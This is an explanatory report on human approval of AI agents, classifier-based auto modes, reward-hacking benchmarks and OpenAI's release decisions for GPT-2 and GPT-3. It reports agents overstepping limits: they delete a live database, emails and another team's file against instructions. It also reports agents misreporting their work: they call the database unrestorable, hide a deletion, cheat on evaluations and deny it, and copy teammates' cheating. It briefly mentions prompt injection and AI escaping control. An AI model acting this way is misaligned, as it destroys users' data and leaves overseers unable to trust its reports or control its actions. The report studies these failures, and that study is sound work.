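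The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, along with better models.

By the summer, approval had become a formality for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. A quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, often broad enough to cover almost anything.

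An approval rate of 97% might only mean that nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

In the earlier insurance example, a reviewer who caught 80% of the mistakes was worth paying for if the average mistake cost more than £625. The threshold rises to about £3,700 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% and £10,000 for one who catches 5%. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, so people probably do better on their own projects. But even a reviewer three times as good would miss most of the dangerous commands.

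Anthropic responded by taking the person out of routine decisions. In March 2026 it had introduced an optional "auto mode", in which a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is so large that the classifier would probably still do better in a less favourable test.

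People dropped the human check, as Branwen predicted, but Anthropic replaced it with one that takes less human effort. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's account of its customers' experience, gives almost the same reason as Branwen: human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic's early 2026 data on other companies' agents, which reach Claude through the API, suggested more cautious use. Anthropic estimated that 73% of function calls had a person in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. People were involved in 87% of calls for simple tasks but only 67% for complex ones. That is the opposite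 of what you would want if the aim is to check the work most likely to go wrong, but approving every step is harder when there are hundreds of them. Claude made these estimates from single calls, so they are rough.

### Why firms deploy agents

A firm may use agents because they save work, or because it fears its rivals will get ahead. These motives are easy to confuse, since a manager under pressure from rivals will also talk about productivity.

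In 2025, IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that 61% were adopting agents. Asked about technology in general, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their most common motive, at 73%, was to raise productivity and spend less time on manual work. Two thirds of their systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so most of these firms were not competing on reaction speed, as high-speed traders do. Most of the agents (68%) took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

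Chief executives decide budgets and builders see daily use, so both groups may be right. Fear of rivals seems to affect when a firm buys agents and how much it spends. Whether people then stop approving each step depends more on how annoying the approvals are. According to Anthropic, the American payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they had begun to skip the checks altogether. Hobbyists gave OpenClaw access to their email even though they have no competitors.

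There is some evidence that agents make people more productive. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more finished pieces of code. Keen and skilled users probably adopt it first, which may explain some of the difference. *45 Thoughts About Agents* warns that much of the effort people put into coding agents goes into making them better at coding with agents. But it also describes an agent-written app that saves the writer an hour a day by summarising newsletters and podcasts.

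Rules to slow this trend would meet resistance because many people remove human approval when it wastes their time. They would try to get around a rule requiring it even if all their rivals obeyed. If firms removed approval only because they feared their competitors, they would welcome a rule that bound all of them.

### When deployed agents fail

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had told it to make no more changes without permission, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the database, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan.

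In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the earlier text to fit the model's limit. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and OpenClaw began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

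Both users had asked for a tool, but the requirement for approval appeared only in the model's prompt, and the scaffold had full permission to delete. A scaffold that blocked all deletions until the user clicked a button would have prevented both accidents, however the model behaved. Second Thoughts notes that an agent is more useful if it has more data and doesn't have to ask, "but the longer its leash, the more harm it can do".

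Nobody knows how common such failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of users' public complaints about agents. A language model classified 17% of them as involving destructive actions. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and almost 80% as causing no damage or only a recoverable loss. The project did not verify the reports. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can be used to identify types of failure but not to estimate how often they happen.

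### The Gray Swan tracker

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cheat, at least in the situations they include. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's check by cheating, without doing what the person who set the task wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using,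 then finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
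| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon. The large differences are real, and they exist within companies as well as between them. Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best, so a customer who switches to another model from the same company to save money may get a much less trustworthy agent.

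Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a customer whose work resembled that scenario would often see it cheat. A low score also doesn't show that a model is safe from other dangers, such as indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of this. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

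In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already reported finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The rules of its hacking tests explicitly banned certain shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models afterwards, most did not admit to doing anything wrong. OpenAI's newer models did far better in Gray Swan's test, but the tasks were different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

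Agents that work together may behave worse than these rates suggest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated successfully, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that checks its agents' output may therefore also have to remove rejected work from the record that other agents read.

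### Firms that kept or restored human review

Some firms have required more human review after an accident. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing division let Kiro, the company's coding agent, fix a problem in a live system. According to the *Financial Times*, Kiro deleted the environment to rebuild it, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but began requiring a second person's review before anyone could change live systems.

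In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. The next year its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered the quality of the service. Klarna started hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the assistant for routine questions.

More often, firms have people review the finished work instead of approving each step. At Adobe, agents in auto mode update the pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers check the finished changes. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Some evidence suggests people are better at this kind of review than at approving single commands.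 Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and users have fewer plans to review.

Reviewers may still get used to approving whatever they see. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments they left fell by 22%. This is consistent with reviewers no longer reading the code, though some of the change may reflect better code.

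## What did OpenAI decide about GPT-2 and GPT-3, and why?

OpenAI first held back a language model in 2019, because it was worried about the text the model could produce, not about agents. It feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to mass-produce lies and spam, so it delayed them, then published all of them within nine months. In 2020 it kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. Most later arguments about withholding models first came up in these two cases.

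### GPT-2 and the fear of automated disinformation

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue the text for a page or more. In one sample, it continued an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and added a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. But according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable text only about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

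OpenAI published a research paper and a small version of GPT-2, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could build an equivalent, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

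Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff for his thesis and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior employee, recalled people telling him not to release GPT-2 before the American midterm elections in November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he generated fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He shared the results with his colleagues, who became more worried.

Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron and a member of the policy team, "Robin", described the decision as partly symbolic. They expected much more dangerous models within a few years, and thought researchers would be unprepared to hold those back if nobody had tried it before. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. Cameron mentioned a Google blog post from January 2019 that listed "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model.

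In May OpenAI named its plan "staged release". It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each, while sharing the unreleased ones with selected partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
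| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.)

The largest GPT-2 model scored as barely more convincing than the one people could already download, so OpenAI reasoned that this last release would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism or anarchism, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

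OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but warned that this wasn't good enough to use alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At that level, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and only 10 human-written ones.

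The lack of visible misuse, one reason for the final release, is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because OpenAI could see little of what people did with downloaded copies. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models from other groups had also contributed to the release.

### The case against staged release

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published one of the fullest criticisms later that February. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought OpenAI had handled the decision badly. Most research on language models was open. Google had published its model BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their work secret, but the expectation of openness discourages them from doing so. If a respected lab abandoned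 that expectation on safety grounds, others could use safety as an excuse to do the same.

EFF also complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without a proper risk assessment, and had let a few journalists, but no academics, try the full model. This led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", which independent experts could not check.

OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a company about a flaw in its program and publishing the details once it has had time to fix it. EFF objected that no company could fix people's willingness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. OpenAI later addressed the second objection with a schedule of releases. The first still stands, although a delay can give teachers, journalists and websites some time to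 prepare.

Other critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Shevlane quotes a researcher who noted that GPT-2 had improved the best score on a standard test by 0.8, from 18.3 to 17.5, and added, "So it's dangerous now." The test measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. The researcher was right that the scientific advance was modest, since OpenAI had mostly enlarged an existing design. But a small advance can still matter if it is enough to make fake articles believable.

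Some suspected that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is impressive, and Shevlane found that academics already resented how much credit companies got for their papers. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it needed money, so attention was valuable. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. What a lab gives up is better evidence of its sincerity than the wording of its warning, and OpenAI gave up rather little by waiting nine months to release the full model.

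The most practical objection was that secrecy held up work on defences. Rowan Zellers led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, along with programs to detect its output. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers would have no answer when hostile groups built their own. His team held back its largest version at first, but when researchers emailed him for it, he looked them up on Google and then sent it. OpenAI also gave its unreleased models to four universities and institutes, but it chose the recipients itself.

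Opinion was less divided than the headlines suggested. The day after the announcement, fast.ai (2019) published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. It made the case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

A better defence of OpenAI came from outside the company. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had made his own copy of GPT-2 and intended to publish it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, told him about Russian disinformation campaigns but did not quite persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether a lab could take its time over a worrying model without everyone making fun of it. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his copy private.

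This argument works even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it is stronger than the one about fake news. One drawback, which OpenAI's critics noticed, is that a lab that warns people about a weak model may find it harder to get their attention later. Both sides were arguing mainly about precedent, because EFF feared that companies would learn to keep secrets and the institute's researcher feared that they would learn to publish everything.

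### Brundage's objection in 2025

In a March 2025 post on safety, OpenAI gave a less flattering account of its caution over GPT-2. It cited the model as an example of treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which it described as the only way to practise for human-level AI if you expect it to arrive in a sudden jump. By then OpenAI expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems, learn from how people use them and improve the safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment.

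Miles Brundage worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports his objection that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage wrote that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that the new account made concerns look alarmist, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

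Brundage was defending his own work, but the record mostly supports him. OpenAI's 2019 announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden arrival of human-level AI. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) gave much the same account as Brundage, saying it had released the model in stages, seen little sign of misuse, and then published the full version.

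Shevlane's interviews partly support the 2025 version, since staff did see GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models, and Cameron spoke of "discontinuous jumps in capability". But practising early also makes sense if progress is gradual. Little harm followed, but that doesn't show the caution was excessive, because nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use the model.

### GPT-3 becomes a product

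GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could do many tasks from a description and a few examples in the prompt, without further training. A user could ask for the French word for "cheese" by writing "sea otter ==> loutre de mer" and then "cheese ==>". GPT-3 could also write news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones, so the original worry about GPT-2 had become more realistic.

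OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without releasing the model's weights. According to Cameron, it had already delayed the paper by some months, partly out of concern about the race towards human-level AI. The delay was stressful because another lab might have published first. OpenAI then tried not to draw attention to the results, aiming for what Cameron described as "a really big, dull paper". It published no blog post, and the paper discussed the model's weaknesses at length and did not display samples of its writing prominently.

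On 11 June OpenAI opened a private beta of its GPT-3 API to invited users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API would be free for two months. Early users included Reddit, the study app Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The API had started in January as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more of its staff could try them. Then people realised that they might be able to sell it. Cameron said the agreement with Microsoft gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

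In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models:

- **Revenue.** Sales would help pay for research, safety work and policy work.
- **The cost of running the model.** Large models take expertise to operate and are very expensive to run, so published weights would mainly benefit larger companies. An API would let smaller ones use the models too.
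- **Misuse.** OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models. With an API, it could start with a few users, add more over time and cut off anyone who did harm.

### Did safety and commerce point the same way?

The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the API and also released the weights, so that a small company could rent the model and a university with enough processors could run its own copy. The case for withholding therefore rests on the other two reasons, which are the only ones OpenAI quoted when it recalled its motives in the 2024 comment.

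OpenAI's motives of earning revenue and preventing misuse are hard to separate because both require control over access. OpenAI can't cut off or charge a spammer who has his own copy of the model. Shevlane likewise writes that the ability to tackle misuse goes "hand-in-hand" with selling the model. Controlling access did have a safety benefit. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines.

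Cases where the two motives conflict are more informative. OpenAI reviewed every proposed application before launch and was wary of open-ended ones that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It preferred designs that kept a human in the loop. Under these rules, which it later loosened, OpenAI turned away some paying customers and slowed down others, which is decent evidence that it took misuse seriously.

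OpenAI's researchers had written a dull paper about GPT-3 to avoid attention, but the company's need to attract customers for the product outweighed that concern. Early users began posting demonstrations, and interest rose sharply in mid-July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets and found that mentions of GPT-3 went from almost none to around 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working software, which was much easier to appreciate than the charts in the paper.

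OpenAI limited academic access because researchers brought in little money and each one was another user to supervise. By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications to its academic programme and had started with "a very limited number". It gave priority to research on fairness and on how the models represent people.

Not deploying GPT-3 at all would have earned OpenAI nothing, so safety would have been the only reason to do it. Instead, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access. It may honestly have judged the risk acceptable, but a company that cared only about money would have made the same choice. The decision is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety cost it a lot of money.

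Making GPT-3 a product was also a change of plan. *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*, an article from the time, quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it intended to license some of its technology instead. Within about a year, it was both building a product and licensing its technology.

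### What is known of the internal dispute

The evidence is fairly weak for the common story that OpenAI's safety researchers opposed the GPT-3 API, lost, and left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the vice-president who had led the GPT-3 project, did leave at the end of 2020, along with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure in a notice that listed the API among the year's achievements. When Shevlane finished his thesis in 2022, the group had not publicly criticised OpenAI. He wrote that onlookers had *inferred* a conflict between safety and commerce, usually citing the API as their example.

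According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, the safety team worried before the launch that GPT-3 was good at writing code, because a program that wrote code well enough might rewrite its own and escape human control. After the launch the team kept asking for tighter controls, and the company largely overruled it. GPT-3 was nowhere near able to rewrite itself and escape, but the team had identified the skill that later coding agents depend on.

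In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao (2025) describes how Amodei and his co-founders lost trust in Altman. They believed that he had not been open about the Microsoft deal, and that he told people what they wanted to hear until it was too late to object. They found this alarming in someone developing a technology that might threaten humanity. Hao does not quote the founders on these views or name who told her about them.

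The chapter also shows that the dispute was not simply between a cautious camp and a reckless one, since Hao sums up Amodei's view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". Elsewhere in the book she reports that he wanted OpenAI to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could use its lead over other labs to make the models safe. But the lead would last only until rivals learned how to catch up, and Amodei's own team published a detailed paper on GPT-3.

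Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2026) relies on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, most of them unnamed. Much of her account concerns power and credit. Amodei wanted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman kept off the language project, and got his way. In another argument, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, then denied making the accusation. Hagey reports no dispute about the GPT-3 API itself.

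She does describe an earlier disagreement about publicity. In 2016 Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei and later sat on OpenAI's board, doubted that broadcasting the most optimistic forecasts was wise. Dario Amodei thought the government should hear first. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AI. He considered a mix of 75% public good and 25% market ideal.

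Amodei told an interviewer that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders' sincerity, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Although he led the GPT-3 project, he had realised that people at the top made the decisions about governance, safety studies and release. His account is the best evidence that release strategy played a part in the split, though he now runs a competitor. It shows that he objected to who made the decisions, but not that he would have refused to launch the API.

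### Microsoft's exclusive licence

In September 2020 OpenAI granted Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI said that nothing would change for other customers, who could keep using the API. *Thoughts on the GPT3 Decision (2020)* (2021), a data-security blog post, explains that only Microsoft received the underlying code and the trained model. With these, Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own products without going through the API.

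The licence fits the revenue motive better than the misuse motive. OpenAI had argued that the API would let it monitor how people used the model and adjust their access. For Microsoft's products, the public would have to rely on Microsoft to do this. The risk was still much smaller than if OpenAI had published the weights, because Microsoft had a reputation to protect and, having paid for exclusivity, good reason not to let the weights leak.

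Critics of OpenAI's secrecy saw the licence as confirmation of what EFF had feared in 2019. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, a small model, on safety grounds, and 19 months later it gave one of the world's largest companies sole access to the inner workings of GPT-3, a much better one. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, complained that this looked like the opposite of open. OpenAI's fear of misuse may have been sincere both times, but outsiders now had a much harder time judging whether it was.

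### Open, secret or through an API?

Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, came to think that GPT-3 should be open. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to rebuild the model and publish it. He argued that researchers needed to understand how such models work while they were still fairly safe, because future versions might be very dangerous. Many who wanted to do this work had little money. An API didn't help them much, because it returned text and hid the calculations that produced it.

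A lab can partly answer this objection by giving trusted researchers deeper access, but it then has to decide whom to trust. Publishing the model avoids that problem but permanently gives everyone access. Publishing GPT-3 would probably have caused only modest direct harm, because others have since published comparable models without any known catastrophe. But OpenAI could not have known this in June 2020, and it doesn't mean that the next model would be equally harmless.

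Leahy also thought that OpenAI should never have drawn attention to GPT-3. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers had considered it silly to keep making models bigger, which had usefully slowed progress. "And OpenAI just torched all of that," he said, calling it potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. He was worried about acceleration risk, which Hao defines as the risk of heightening competition between companies or countries and so making AI advance dangerously fast.

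His two positions are compatible. He would have preferred that nobody learn what a very large model could do. But once people knew, wealthy rivals could build their own, and keeping the weights private mainly shut out researchers who couldn't.

On this view, the choice between an API and open weights matters much less than the demonstration that making models larger works. SuperSummary describes a rush of interest after the launch at Google, Facebook and Chinese companies such as Huawei. But Hao's book also reports that executives at most of these companies did not commit very large sums until ChatGPT's success in late 2022. GPT-3 seems to have persuaded researchers well before it persuaded the executives who controlled budgets. It's also hard to say how long OpenAI could have kept the benefits of size secret, since Google had invented the underlying design and was training its own large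 language models, and OpenAI needed results to show Microsoft.

Those who favoured the API saw it as an improvement on both staged release and secrecy. Robin described it as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide whether to publish a whole model. With an API, it could approve a program that summarises documents and refuse one that floods social media with posts, while outsiders could still study the model's behaviour. The full-sized GPT-3 also proved much harder to copy than GPT-2, so people who wanted to misuse it had fewer ways around OpenAI's rules.

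OpenAI's case for the API is convincing on misuse. The API let people benefit from GPT-3 while OpenAI kept the power to cut off anyone who misused it, and neither full publication nor secrecy offered both. But the API does nothing to prevent acceleration, and may make it worse, because thousands of users advertise what the model can do. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by opening the API later, or to fewer people under an agreement not to post their results. It would then have learned less about misuse and earned less money.

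## Can a lab release a model and keep it from being used as an agent?

OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was the first serious attempt to sell access to a language model while controlling what customers built around it. Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's permission to offer an application to the public. OpenAI was mainly worried about harmful text, not agents, since GPT-3 made too many mistakes to be a useful agent. Even so, its rules kept many applications from using GPT-3 as much more than a tool.

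### The GPT-3 production review

In its approval process, called a production review, OpenAI asked whether an application was of a kind it already supported, how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, explains that OpenAI decided case by case, so developers could not be sure of the answer until they applied. They also had to supply a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and their plans for growth. They did not have to explain the software in detail; in the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, OpenAI told a developer that a high-level summary was enough.

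OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially easy to misuse. At the other extreme, Tingiris describes a program that answers questions only from a file its developer wrote. OpenAI's guidelines suggested that the company would almost always approve such a program. Developers could make riskier applications safer with filters, limits on topics and length, or a human in the loop.

OpenAI sometimes accepted a use only if a human reviewed the output. Its guidelines listed writing much of a video's script as a disapproved use. In the thread *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, a developer pointed out that OpenAI encouraged help with articles, which seemed no different. OpenAI replied that help with scripts was fine too, as long as there was a human in the loop. Its *Sharing & publication policy* also told people to check each piece of output before posting it, and to publish it under their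 own name or their company's.

OpenAI did not allow applications that generated tweets or Instagram posts. It was also wary of open-ended companion chatbots because, according to an answer in the thread *Is it allowed if I use the API*, people might become attached to them, misuse them, or turn to them for medical or legal advice.

The best-known case was Samantha, a chatbot that the game developer Jason Rohrer built on GPT-3 and let other people customise. One man made a version that imitated his dead fiancée. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, OpenAI would keep the service online only if Rohrer stopped users from creating their own chatbots, filtered sensitive topics and installed a tool to monitor conversations. He refused, and in September 2021 OpenAI began to cut him off. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) quotes him calling the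 idea that such chatbots were dangerous "laughable". About 15 months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to the public.

In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, OpenAI warned chatbot developers that if someone connected the API to machinery, unexpected output could injure people or damage property. This was the only risk it listed that involved machines taking action. The others came from what people might read. The developer who started the thread complained that OpenAI had changed its rules and no longer allowed his application, which was already half built.

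Unlike monitoring alone, the review let OpenAI ask what would happen to the model's output and whether a person would check it. But OpenAI had to trust the answer, and a developer could remove the human check after getting approval.

### Why OpenAI dropped the review

OpenAI dismantled the system in about a year. On 18 November 2021 it dropped the waitlist for the API, though it still reviewed applications before launch. From 25 October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. A mix of automated and manual monitoring replaced registration, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

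OpenAI explained that its safeguards had improved. When it dropped the waitlist, OpenAI (2021) cited a free filter for harmful content and models that followed instructions better. The following March, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) added that the company had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

The lessons give this explanation some support. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways other than those it had feared most. It had prepared for political disinformation and for malware written with Codex, its programming model, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

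OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

Asking developers about misuse in advance works poorly if neither they nor the reviewer can predict it. Monitoring lets a company learn from what people do. But OpenAI did not report how much misuse it missed, so the figure of "hundreds" doesn't show how good its monitoring was. The company also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse that it had no clear policy on.

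The work and delay of reviewing applications probably mattered as well. By November 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the API. If 10,000 of them had each submitted one application a year, and each application had taken two hours to review, OpenAI would have needed about a dozen full-time reviewers. It could have afforded to hire them, but developers would still have had to wait, and some would have given up. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for them.

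The evidence that competition played a part is circumstantial. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened a model of about GPT-3's size to the public, and by mid-2022 people could download BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, so a strict review was becoming a reason to choose another supplier. OpenAI did not cite competition as a motive, and the same changes would have made sense for a company that simply wanted more customers. Most likely, OpenAI came to see the review as an obstacle to growth, and as less necessary because its monitoring had improved.

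Replacing the review with monitoring made sense for spam, which a provider can often recognise from the text. Monitoring works less well for agents, because the provider can't tell from the text whether a person will approve an action. AutoGPT appeared less than five months after OpenAI stopped registering applications. The old review might not have stopped it either, since people ran AutoGPT on their own computers through their own API accounts.

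### The current rules on autonomous use

The main providers now allow agents but require human involvement in some consequential uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the automation of "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since 20 November 2026 replaces "decisions" with "actions" and explicitly includes transactions and submissions, which makes it harder to argue that an agent that files a legal document is only carrying out a task. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) also set a minimum age of 18 for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, and banned automated stock trading.

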